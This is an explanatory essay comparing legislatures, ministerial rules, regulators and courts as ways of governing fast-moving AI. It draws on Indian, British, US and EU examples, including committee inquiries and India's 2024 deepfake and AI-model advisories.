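# Legislative committees versus executive rulemaking for governing fast-moving AI

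## Four ways democracies make rules for AI

Democracies make rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in four main ways. A legislature can pass a statute (primary legislation), usually after a parliamentary committee (a small group of legislators who take evidence and examine bills) has reviewed the text. A minister can use a power granted by a statute to make binding rules (delegated legislation), or can send companies an advisory, a written instruction that the statute does not itself make binding. An independent regulator, a public body with some legal protection from ministers' instructions, can write rules for the field it supervises. A court can decide what the law already requires when someone brings a case.

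Most countries use all four at once. People disagree about which should lead when the technology changes quickly, and the debate is often confused because "committee" and "rule" mean different things in Delhi, Brussels and Washington.

The differences are clearest when the same rule is made in each of the four ways. Suppose a rule required anyone who publishes an AI-made video to label it as AI-made. Legislators have proposed similar rules. *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a running survey by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world body of national parliaments, lists a French bill of December 2024 to require labels on AI-generated images and an Indian bill of February 2025 aimed at deepfakes made or shared without consent or without a digital watermark. India has since introduced labelling rules by ministerial action.

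### A bill, a committee and a vote

In the United States, only a member of the House or Senate can introduce the labelling bill. In the House, the Speaker then sends it to the committee that covers the subject, and the Senate uses a similar process. What happens next depends mostly on the committee's chair. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), and the chair chooses which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members vote on amendments. A chair who dislikes the labelling bill can stop it by scheduling neither.

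If the committee votes the bill out, a House majority can pass it fairly quickly. Passage is harder in the Senate, where ending debate usually takes three-fifths of senators. Both chambers must agree to identical text, and the president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. So the people who can stop the bill include a committee chair, a minority of senators and the president. Once enacted, the law binds everyone it covers until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

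In the European Union, the executive, the European Commission, drafts the proposal, and committees of the European Parliament rewrite it. According to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, a lead committee appoints a rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's report and leads the negotiations, and the other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to push their own amendments. The full Parliament then votes on the amended text. The Council, where national governments sit, has an equal say, and neither side faces a time limit at first reading. In practice, Parliament and the Council settle most of the text in informal talks called trilogues, and each must then formally approve the deal, as the Council of the EU's *Ordinary legislative procedure* explains.

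Committees can rewrite a bill extensively. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023), prepared for two committees' joint vote on the EU's AI Act in May 2023, ran to 351 pages. A duty to label video would take up a few lines in such a list, and any political group could try to change them.

Britain splits the work between two kinds of committee. A public bill committee, which the House of Commons sets up for a single bill, goes through the text line by line, hears witnesses and votes on amendments. According to the UK Parliament's *General Committees (including Public Bill Committees)*, it has between 16 and about 50 members in proportion to party strength, so the government always has a majority. An opposition MP who wants a stricter label therefore needs the minister's agreement or a rebellion by government MPs. Still, Democratic Audit's *Incorrect assumptions about bill committees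 can damage perceptions* (2016) lists the belief that this stage changes nothing among the myths about Parliament.

Select committees, the British parliamentary committees better known outside Westminster, don't legislate, so a report in favour of labelling AI video would not itself change the law. Each departmental select committee in the Commons has up to 11 members, who choose an inquiry, gather evidence and publish findings. The government usually has 60 days to reply, according to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, but the Institute for Government, a London think tank, says replies often take longer.

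India's standing committees fall somewhere in between. Since 1993, a permanent committee of MPs from both houses has followed each ministry's work, and ministers may not join. These committees examine subjects and budgets, but they examine a bill only if the presiding officer of either house refers it to them (Indian Kanoon, *Section 331E in Rules of Procedure and Conduct of Business*). The minister in charge of a bill can instead send it to a temporary committee or press the presiding officer not to refer it. PRS Legislative Research's *Making legislative scrutiny rigorous and process driven* counts 11 referrals out of 42 bills in the current Lok Sabha, the lower house, as of its winter session in 2025. When a committee receives a bill, it recommends changes, which the government can decline.

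An Indian labelling bill could thus become law without any committee having read it. A committee can also call for labelling when there is no bill, much as the Standing Committee on Home Affairs did in August 2025, when it urged mandatory watermarking for all digital content in a report on cybercrime.

### A minister's rule or advisory

Here the legislature has already given ministers the power to make rules, perhaps many years earlier. In India, section 87 of the Information Technology Act, which the Indian legal reference site LawGist carries in full, allows the central government to make rules on many matters, including the guidelines that online platforms must observe. Ministry officials write the labelling rule. If the law requires them to publish a draft first, the committee that checks such rules says in the Lok Sabha's *Subordinate Legislation Committee* that the public should get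 at least 30 clear days to comment. The government then publishes the final rule in the official gazette. This step, called notification, gives the rule its legal effect.

Parliament reviews the rule after the government has made it. The government must lay the rule before both houses for 30 sitting days, and the houses can modify or annul it only if both agree. Anything done under the rule before then stays valid. The Committee on Subordinate Legislation, which has up to 15 members and no ministers, separately checks whether the rule stays within the power that Parliament delegated. A company that objects can go to court, but a platform that ignores the rule risks losing its safe harbour, the protection from liability for what its users post.

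An advisory skips nearly all of this. The ministry writes to the companies and tells them to label AI video. It issues no notification and lays nothing before Parliament, so MPs get no formal chance to object. The advisory has correspondingly little legal force, but a company may still comply because the same ministry drafts the binding rules.

British ministers make similar rules through secondary legislation. About three-quarters of it goes through the negative procedure, according to the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation*. Under this procedure, a rule signed by the minister stays law unless either house votes it down, usually within 40 days. The rest needs a vote of approval in both houses. The Commons debates these rules mostly in committees of 16 to 18 MPs, who are usually not experts in the subject, and debate is normally limited to 90 minutes. Parliament can normally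 accept or reject the text but not amend it. The Commons last annulled a rule under the negative procedure in 1979 and last refused to approve one in 1978. The House of Lords last annulled one in 2000 and last refused to approve one in 2015. For emergencies, some statutes allow a rule to take effect on signature and lapse unless Parliament approves it within a few weeks, which is how the government imposed the coronavirus lockdowns in England and Wales.

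In the EU, the Commission fills the minister's role, using powers that a particular EU law gives it. The American president can issue executive orders, which direct federal agencies and which a later president can revoke. An order could require agencies to label their own AI videos, or tell an agency to start writing a rule for everyone else. But it could not require a private video company to label its videos unless a statute authorized that.

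### A regulator's rule or guidance

A regulator's rule is legally also delegated legislation. It differs from a minister's rule in who writes it and how far politicians can instruct the writer. The rulemaking procedure is most explicit in the United States, where the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) sets it out for agencies generally, including independent ones.

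The agency first needs a statute that covers the subject. It then publishes a proposed labelling rule with its reasons and legal authority, and invites comments from anyone, normally for 30 to 60 days, or 180 or more if the matter is complex. It must base the final rule on the record of evidence, not on a count of comments for and against, and explain how it dealt with the major criticisms. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules before they are proposed and again before they are final, so the agency is at best partly protected from political instruction. The final rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 for a major rule, and is binding like a statute.

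Congress can then reject the rule through a resolution of disapproval, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Anyone the rule harms can sue. The agency must go through notice and comment again to amend or withdraw the rule. An agency with "good cause", such as an urgent threat to public safety, can issue a rule first and take comments later.

Guidance is quicker because an agency can publish its reading of an existing law without a comment period. It can say, for instance, that passing off an AI-made video as real footage counts as deception. Guidance may not impose a new requirement, such as a general duty to label every AI video. Regulators can also bring cases under the laws they already enforce. *The three challenges of AI regulation*, a 2023 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, quotes Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission,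 the main US consumer protection regulator: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

### A court judgment

A judge cannot decide that AI video needs a label unless someone brings a case, and a case can raise the issue in two ways.

One is a claim for harm, such as when a woman whose face appears in an unlabelled AI video sues the company that made the tool or the platform that spread the video. She argues that the defendant owed her a duty of care, which in common-law countries such as India, Britain and the United States is the general obligation to avoid foreseeable harm to others. If she wins, the defendant must pay or change its conduct. The judgment binds only the parties, but lower courts will follow a higher court's reasoning in later cases, and other companies may start to label their videos to avoid being sued. The losing side can appeal.

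In judicial review, a court examines whether a rule or decision is within the law and the constitution. Here the labelling rule already exists, made by one of the other routes, and somebody wants it removed. American courts ask whether the agency exceeded its authority, skipped the required procedure, acted arbitrarily or breached the constitution. A court that finds a fault usually sends the rule back to the agency to repair. In certain cases people can also sue an agency head for failing to act in time. Courts can therefore delay or speed up rulemaking by the other routes, but they seldom write the rules themselves.

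### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Most of the argument about these routes is about time. The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules for it. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) traces it to work by the American legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues in 2011, and to a 1980 argument by David Collingridge. The pacing problem and Collingridge's argument are often discussed together, but they describe different problems.

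Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology is easy to steer early on, when few people depend on it but nobody can say what it will do to society. By the time its effects are plain, changing course is expensive. When AI video was new, a government could have asked a handful of developers to build a label into their tools, but it would not have known whether the harm would be fraud, election fakes or sexual abuse. Once thousands of apps and editing workflows exist without a label, the harms are well documented but adding one is expensive.

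A faster legislature would narrow the pacing gap but would not ease Collingridge's dilemma, because it would act earlier, when people know least. So advocates of quick ministerial rules have to show that the rules are also easy to change later, and advocates of slow deliberation have to show that the extra months produce knowledge.

The best-known recent statement of the mismatch is in the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Policymakers therefore face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof can leave people exposed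 to harm. According to the report, by its publication in February 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

The EU's AI Act is the obvious example on the legislative side. The Commission proposed it in 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while Parliament and the Council were still considering the Act, and changed what most legislators thought AI was. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

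The wording of a rule matters as well as who makes it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rules that place duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and the threshold may miss those gains. A rule such as "Label AI-made video" should stay useful for longer because it names a result rather than a technique, but someone will still have to decide whether it covers a film in which AI only cleaned up the sound.

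### Five tests

Advocates of the four routes disagree mostly about speed, technical knowledge, ease of revision, capture and accountability. Each can serve as a test of the routes, but none can be measured cleanly because no country has made the same AI rule by all four routes under the same conditions. Comparisons across countries mix the effect of the route with differences in politics, courts and the size of the local AI industry.

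Speed is the time between the start of work on a rule and the day it binds someone. Both points are hard to date. Work on a bill may begin with a committee inquiry years before its introduction, and a rule may be formally in force well before anyone enforces it. The finished rules are also a biased sample, since a bill that dies in committee has no completion date. An advisory that companies are free to ignore also has to count for less than a statute, even if the advisory takes a week and the statute takes three years.

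Technical knowledge means what the rule-makers understand about the technology when they decide. Outsiders can see only indirect signs of it, such as members' careers, witness lists and staff numbers. Democratic Audit found that on average nearly two-thirds of MPs on a British bill committee have some relevant experience or knowledge. That figure is useful for bills on local government, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone on a committee could judge a watermarking method. Some technical knowledge is unavailable to rule-makers whichever route they use. AI developers keep much of what they know about their systems to themselves, Bengio and colleagues write, and researchers can't yet reliably explain why a model produces a particular output.

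Revisability is how quickly and easily a rule-maker can correct a rule that proves wrong or out of date. The formal steps are easy to list, but rule-makers may not take them. A rule that nobody has amended in ten years may still work well, or it may be too hard to change.

Capture happens when a rule-maker serves those it regulates, or the government of the day, instead of the public. It is probably the hardest to observe, because it depends on the rule-maker's motives. Brookings pointed out that licences for AI developers, which the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft had asked for, would protect the companies already in the lead. That is a reason for suspicion, but an honest regulator could also choose a licensing rule. Lobbying registers and published comments show who asked for what, but not why they got it.

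Accountability means that an identifiable person or body has to answer for a rule, and that the public can respond by voting, demanding reasons or suing. Here too, formal duties are easy to see, such as the 60-day reply to a select committee or an American agency's statement of reasons, but their effects are harder to see. The Commons has not annulled a minister's rule since 1979, but the voting record would look the same whether MPs were failing to check ministers or ministers were dropping rules they expected MPs to reject.

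## The case for legislatures and their committees

People who want legislatures to lead on AI argue that rules made in an assembly have qualities that a minister's rules lack, and seldom claim that legislatures are quick. Witnesses give evidence in public, so outsiders can see who asked for what. Opposition members sit on the committee and can ask questions that officials would rather avoid. A statute can bind ministers, police forces and benefit offices as well as companies. It also tends to last, because a government that dislikes it has to win a vote to remove it. By contrast, President Trump needed only a signature to revoke President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

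These claims describe legislatures at their best. India, Britain and the United States have each held a long parliamentary inquiry into AI since 2023, or something close to one, so the claims can now be checked against their records.

### Why an assembly should decide

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the general case for legislatures in two 1999 books, *The Dignity of Legislation* and *Law and Disagreement*. He was responding to legal theorists who admired courts as places of principle and saw statutes as mere products of political bargaining. He argues that people disagree about justice and rights, sincerely and after careful thought, but still need a common rule. Since they disagree about which rule is right, its authority has to come from how it was made. In a legislature, several hundred members from different places and parties debate a fixed text, and then each vote counts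 the same. Those who lose have a reason to accept the result because the procedure gave their view as much weight as anyone else's.

Much of AI policy fits this description. Engineering expertise can't settle whether employers should be allowed to use software to infer a job applicant's emotions, or how much inconvenience satirists should accept so that fewer people are fooled by faked videos. Other questions, such as which watermark survives compression, fit it poorly. Waldron's argument is also about whole assemblies, so it gives no special standing to a committee of thirty members. It is weaker where party leaders have decided the result before the debate starts.

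### What a committee is supposed to add

The best-known argument for committees comes from the American political scientist Keith Krehbiel, in *Information and Legislative Organization* (1991). Building on models he had published with Thomas Gilligan in the late 1980s, he argued that legislators care about outcomes but usually don't know what outcomes the policies they vote on will produce, and that committees exist to find this out for the whole chamber.

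Suppose a House wants AI labels to reach a certain level of effectiveness. It can choose how strict the law is, but it doesn't know how easily people can remove the labels. In the model, the outcome is *x* = *p* + *ω*, where *p* is the policy and *ω* is unknown but equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A member's loss is the square of the distance between *x* and the outcome that member wants. If the House knows only the distribution of *ω*, it has to set *p* for the average case, and its expected loss is 1/12, the variance of *ω*. A committee can investigate *ω* and then propose a bill, and the House tries to infer from the bill what the committee has learned.

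If the committee wants the same outcome as the House, it has no reason to mislead and the loss falls to zero. If it wants stricter labels than the House does, it has reason to exaggerate how easily people remove them, and the House will discount what it hears. When the House can amend freely and the two preferred outcomes are at least a quarter of a unit apart, the House learns nothing from the committee's bill. A sensible chamber would therefore want committees that resemble it, with members from opposing wings who can catch each other exaggerating. It might also limit amendments to a committee's bills so that the committee has reason to do the work.

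The rival theory is that committees are made up of members who want favours for their districts. Krehbiel found few congressional committees whose views differed greatly from their chamber's, though political scientists have disputed his measures.

The informational theory is attractive for AI because *ω* is so large. But it was developed to explain Congress, where a committee gives the chamber a bill it can pass. When a British select committee or an Indian standing committee studies a subject, the chamber has nothing to vote on, however much the members learn.

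### India's 27th report

India's longest parliamentary inquiry into AI produced *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), the 27th report of the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. The members chose the subject themselves. They took evidence on 9 January, 5 March and 26 June 2025, and not again until 5 and 27 January 2026. They adopted the report on 27 March and presented it to Parliament on 30 March, nearly 15 months after the first sitting. The five sittings totalled a little over 14 hours, including some unrelated business, and between 12 and 17 of the committee's roughly 30 members attended each.

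The introduction names only witnesses from ministries and other government bodies. The minutes in the appendix show that the committee also heard from NASSCOM, the trade association of the Indian software industry, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, on the morning of the first sitting. They were the only witnesses from outside government. The witness lists include no academic researchers, campaign groups or people harmed by deepfakes. At the last sitting, officials from 13 public bodies shared three and a quarter hours.

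The committee still got useful facts from the ministries. The Ministry of Power disclosed that the AI system for finding defects in power lines was 50% to 80% accurate, depending on the type of defect. The Home Ministry said that the Bureau of Immigration didn't use AI. The IT ministry supplied a budget for the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, with about 205 million rupees for safe and trusted AI, or 0.2% of the total of about 104 billion. The committee published that figure, which journalists and opposition MPs can put to good use, but made no recommendation about it.

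The committee showed similarly little curiosity about rules that bind the state. When asked whether existing law could cope with AI, the Home Ministry cited the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, which it said would help prevent unlawful AI surveillance by private platforms and state actors. Section 17 of the Act lets the central government exempt any state body it names, on grounds that include security and public order. The committee repeated the ministry's account in its own observations without mentioning the exemption.

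In 24 of its 29 numbered paragraphs of observations and recommendations, the committee either hoped for progress or asked a ministry to report on it. Two of its firmer requests concerned legislation. It urged the government to "explore the possibility of a comprehensive legislation" against the misuse of AI, along with age restrictions on some platforms. It also hoped that Parliament would soon pass the Digital India Act, a planned replacement for the Information Technology Act of 2000. The comprehensive law is one of the main recommendations, as PRS Legislative Research noted, but the committee asked the government only to explore the possibility.

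The members were more direct about deepfakes. They urged the IT ministry to "expedite the implementation" of its draft amendments to the IT Rules, which would require labels on synthetically generated information, the rules' term for realistic AI-made audio and video. The ministry had notified the final amendments on 10 February 2026, 48 days before the committee presented its report. The committee does not seem to have meant enforcement of the final rules, since it called them drafts and described the ministry as having invited feedback on them. Someone had evidently updated the report, which gives figures for February 2026 and the results of that month's AI summit in Delhi, but missed the one change in the law that the committee had asked for.

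This counts against the informational theory, because after 15 months of study Parliament's specialist committee was less up to date than the gazette on its own subject. It also gives only modest support to the other arguments. Opposition members were in the room, but Indian committees sit in private, and the published minutes summarise members' questions without attributing them, so a reader can't tell whether an opposition MP or a member of the ruling party asked about job losses. The committee has not dropped the subject. Rediff's *India's IT Committee To Review AI Safety, Deepfakes, Cybersecurity, Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2026) lists synthetic content and AI safety controls among 17 subjects the committee chose in October for 2026–27.

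### Britain, where committees have asked for a bill since 2023

British committees do much better on openness and on the range of witnesses. Their record on getting a law is poor.

In August 2023 the House of Commons technology select committee urged the government in an interim report to put a "tightly focused" AI bill in that November's King's Speech, the government's annual list of planned laws. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the committee warned that if ministers missed this chance, the coming general election would delay any such law until the end of 2025. The proposal was mild, since it would mostly have written the government's existing principles into statute. Ministers replied that they would legislate if existing measures proved inadequate, they had identified targeted remedies, they doubted that companies would carry out voluntary measures, and existing legal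 powers couldn't do the job. The King's Speech contained no AI bill.

The committee rushed out its final report in May 2024, after the election had been called. It proposed that the next government report to Parliament every quarter on whether its own conditions for legislating had been met. It also examined whether funding matched the government's confidence in existing regulators. Ministers had set aside £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills. If that were split equally among the 14 regulators they had asked to publish AI plans, each would get the equivalent of about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain. Advocates of committees have this kind of scrutiny in mind, and it required no technical knowledge of AI.

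The new Labour government seemed to agree with the committee. In the King's Speech of July 2024, ministers said they would seek to legislate on the most powerful models (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). In their formal reply to the committee, they accepted that AI-specific legislation was required and said they would consult on proposals shortly, according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. Evidence from a later inquiry, published by UK Parliament, describes continuing delays to the consultation on a bill that the government had said would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's".

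The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both the Commons and the Lords, ran that later inquiry. It opened in July 2025 and ended with *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September 2026. The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. It heard from academics, campaigners, large technology companies, regulators and the minister for AI, and a law professor, Karen Yeung, was its specialist adviser. *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), the transcript of one session in October 2025, shows ten members questioning four campaign groups in public. One was Privacy International, which says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that its invitation followed from its written submission. India's inquiry has no comparable example of an outside group getting a hearing after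 writing in.

At the time of publication, six of the committee's 12 members were Labour, three were Conservative, two were Liberal Democrat and one was an independent "crossbench" peer. The governing party had no majority, which is unusual at Westminster, and the committee still called for much more law than the government wanted. By Krehbiel's reasoning, a mixed group like this is more believable than a like-minded one.

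Its main demands were a dedicated AI bill and a single independent regulator. The bill would sort AI systems by risk, require prior approval for those posing a high risk to human rights, and ban some uses, including inferring emotions. Rijo notes that the ban would also cover very powerful systems that risk widespread, serious harm and could escape human control. Although the committee argued for primary legislation, it wanted the statute to set out broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice, which officials can update faster.

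Several of the committee's concerns were about the state's use of AI: profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, facial recognition in public places, and detection of benefits fraud. Ministers have an obvious reason to be slow to restrict their own departments' tools. The claim that legislators are more willing to bind the government looks right here, at least when it comes to asking for restrictions.

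The government had until 14 November, two months, to reply, and missed the deadline. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) dates the reply to 20 November and reports that ministers stressed the role of existing specialist regulators. Two days earlier, a different committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, such as the lack of any legal power to inspect AI models before release or halt their deployment, and found that Britain had no legislative framework for the most capable ("frontier") AI models.

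As of early December 2026, the government has no AI bill and no timetable for one. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs, that agreement on international principles should come first. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will reach that agreement in November 2027. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that ministers were still struggling in October to agree how far the rules should go. The technology committee's 2023 warning was too optimistic by at least a year.

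Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to create an AI authority. The House of Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election shortly afterwards. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* records another peer citing the Lords Library's view that the bill would depart from the government's approach. Holmes tried again in 2025. Bills that the government doesn't support rarely get time in the Commons.

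### The Senate's forums and the House task force

American committees can write bills, so Congress ought to be the best case for Krehbiel's theory. In 2023 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, decided that ordinary committee hearings were inadequate. With three colleagues, two of them Republicans, he held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December of that year. At the first, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman met with union and civil rights leaders and more than half of the Senate.

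The forums were closed to the press and the public. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complained that this spared the executives hard questions in the open. She had a point, because the organisers kept the expert testimony but gave up the public evidence, which is one of the main reasons to prefer a legislature.

In May 2024 the four senators published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a roadmap of about 30 pages. They called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research and asked the standing committees to work on many topics, from copyright to deepfakes. The roadmap contained no bill. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a batch of AI bills that July. One would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a statutory basis, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without enacting it.

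The House of Representatives set up its own task force in February 2024, with 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. That December, its members agreed across party lines on a report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, in which they favoured adapting the law sector by sector over passing a single AI statute. The task force ended with that Congress without producing a bill for the House to vote on. Congress has since passed a narrow statute on one of the Senate roadmap's topics. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Bills on frontier AI are still pending.

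### Do committees matter if governments ignore them?

The main objection to this route is that committees advise and governments carry on as before. Three groups of MPs and peers told two British governments to legislate, but there is no bill. India's committee was still asking for faster work on rules that the ministry had already finished. Senators spent a season listening to experts, then handed the results back to the committees they had bypassed.

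Defenders of committees reply that they should be judged instead by how other people use the record they create. In November, campaign groups including Privacy International wrote to Burnham, citing the human rights committee's report and the overdue reply to it. Two weeks later the Liaison Committee asked him in person whether there would be an AI bill, and he had to give an answer that anyone can now cite against him. The record also outlasts the government that ignored it. The ministers who took office in 2024 had to reply to a report written for their predecessors, and they agreed with it.

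This argument has some merit, but none of the examples so far changed policy. Copyright is the best British case where policy did change. Ministers had favoured letting AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) notes that by May 2026 they had confirmed they no longer preferred this, a result the Lords Communications and Digital Committee had pressed for. The committee probably does not deserve most of the credit. Musicians, authors and publishers had campaigned against the plan for more than a year. More importantly, the Lords had held up a data bill that the government needed, voting repeatedly in 2025 to add protections for copyright owners. To get the bill through, ministers accepted a legal duty to report on AI and copyright within nine months. The report was due in March 2026, the month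 they announced the change of position.

The peers who won this were considering a bill that ministers wanted passed. The human rights committee had no such bill, and the same was true in most of the cases above. But the European Parliament's committees could rewrite the AI Act because it couldn't pass without Parliament's consent. So the objection applies to committees that study a subject, and much less to legislators who can hold up a bill.

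Even with a bill to work on, a committee may not change the outcome. In 2019 India's Parliament sent a data protection bill to a joint committee of both houses. The committee worked on it for two years and proposed 81 amendments. Several opposition members formally dissented over the power to exempt government agencies. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022, and a year later it passed a shorter one in about a week without sending it to a committee. The new law kept a wide power to exempt agencies, although defenders of the committee can fairly say that the dissents had made the public aware of the issue.

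Britain's next test is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government supports. The bill tightens security duties on hospitals, energy suppliers and data centres. In October ministers added a clause that, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), gives the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers will also amend the bill to promise a review of whether the new rules should cover the government's own services, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

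## The case for rules made by ministers

When India's parliamentary committee on IT asked in March 2026 for faster work on deepfake labels, the ministry had already published the labelling rules in the gazette. People who want ministers to lead on AI could base much of their case on that episode. A minister can act in weeks. Officials deal with the companies every day and usually hear of a problem before MPs do. A minister can also withdraw a rule that turns out badly without needing a majority or time in a crowded parliamentary session. And ministers, unlike judges, belong to a government that voters can remove.

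India offers the fullest test of these claims, because since late 2023 its government has tried advisories, voluntary guidelines and binding rules on AI.

### The theory of executive action

Elena Kagan, now a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave the democratic version of the argument in "Presidential Administration", a 2001 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. She had worked in Bill Clinton's White House and described how Clinton made the federal agencies' rules his own. His staff reviewed drafts, and he sent agency heads directives telling them what to propose and often announced the results himself. Kagan thought this made government more energetic and easier to hold to account, because few voters could name the official who wrote a rule but they would know to blame the president who announced it. A president also answers to the whole country, unlike a committee chair from one district.

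Her argument fits India and Britain only loosely. Their ministers have to answer questions in Parliament, which a US president doesn't, but their own side usually controls the lower house. The argument also works only when the public can see who made the decision.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, go further in *The Executive Unbound* (2011). They argue that legislatures and courts in a modern state nearly always lag behind events. After the attacks of September 2001, and again in the financial crisis of 2008, Congress quickly gave the executive broad powers and left it to work out how to use them, while the courts mostly became involved later and deferred. Posner and Vermeule think elections and public opinion restrain the executive better than law does, and that a president who wants to be trusted has reason to constrain himself, for instance by appointing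 people from the other party. AI has no single crisis of this kind, but because models improve every month, ministers constantly face a milder version of the same problem.

There is also a formal argument, which uses the same model as the case for committees, with an expert as the one who knows *ω*. Suppose the expert wants labels 0.2 stricter than the House does. If the expert can only advise, the House can learn only whether *ω* lies in the top tenth of its range, and its expected loss is about 0.061, against 0.083 with no advice. If the House lets the expert set the policy, it gets labels 0.2 stricter than it wants every time, for a loss of 0.2², or 0.04. The economist Wouter Dessein worked out this comparison in 2002. In this version of the model, handing over the decision beats taking advice whenever the advice carries any information, and it is worse than deciding without advice only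 when their preferences differ by more than about 0.29.

Legislators should be happy to delegate to a minister who knows more than they do and wants roughly what they want. India's first attempt to control AI models raises doubts about whether ministers meet either condition.

### The advisories of 2023 and 2024

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent social media platforms an advisory on deepfakes on 7 November 2023, after a fake video of the film star Rashmika Mandanna spread widely. It sent another on 26 December. According to NDTV, the December advisory told platforms to follow the existing IT Rules, so it formally added no new requirements.

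The next advisory, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), went much further. Issued on 1 March, it complained that companies were neglecting their duties and told them to offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users only with "the explicit permission of the Government of India". Companies also had to warn users that a model's output might be wrong, keep their systems free of bias and of anything that threatened the electoral process, and mark synthetic media so that others could trace it. They had 15 days to report what they had done. According to SCC Online, an Indian legal news service, the advisory warned of penal consequences for companies that broke the IT Act or the Rules.

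The immediate cause seems to have been the reply Google's Gemini chatbot gave a journalist who asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist". The reply caused outrage in the government, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, called Gemini's handling of the question "malicious" and said it broke the IT Rules and the criminal law. A general election was weeks away. Krutrim, an Indian chatbot, had also been giving users made-up answers since its launch shortly before, but attracted much less official attention.

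The letter did not make clear who needed permission. MeitY addressed it to all "intermediaries" and "platforms". The IT Act defines intermediaries as companies that receive, store or transmit material for other people, such as search engines, web hosts and social networks, but it does not define platforms. Chandrasekhar then posted on social media that start-ups were exempt, and on 4 March the senior minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the ministry meant only social media companies above the size threshold in the IT Rules. The ministry never added either statement to the text.

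MeitY replaced the letter on 15 March, 14 days after issuing it and a day before the companies' reports were due. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), a note by an Indian law firm, presumes that the industry's objections were the reason. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the report. It kept the warnings to users, the clause on bias and elections, and the request to label synthetic media or embed metadata (identifying information inside the file). It was also wider in some respects. Companies now had to keep their AI tools from spreading content that was unlawful under any Indian law, and, as JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) points out, the markings had to identify anyone who altered a deepfake as well as its first creator.

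*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the issue and withdrawal of the 1 March advisory as proof of agility. On his reading, the government wants the economic benefits of AI, prefers to let companies regulate themselves, and steps in when a problem appears. He sees the two weeks in March as a quick return to that position. But he faults the ministry for not saying which platforms it meant, what would happen to those that didn't comply, or what "under-tested" meant.

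The correction was fast, but the episode was almost useless as a trial of the rule, because MeitY withdrew the permission requirement before the first reports were due. It can have learned little about which models the companies considered under-tested, and nothing about whether requiring permission would have prevented any bad answers. It did learn that start-ups and foreign technology firms hated the idea. So the minister didn't know *ω*. He acted because an AI model's answer had offended the government just before an election, which was probably some way from what a typical MP would have wanted an AI rule to address.

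The episode also reflects poorly on Kagan's kind of accountability. Chandrasekhar took public responsibility for the policy, then stood for Parliament in Thiruvananthapuram, Kerala, and lost. But a general election involves too many issues for his defeat to show much about what voters thought of the advisory.

### The rules on synthetic media

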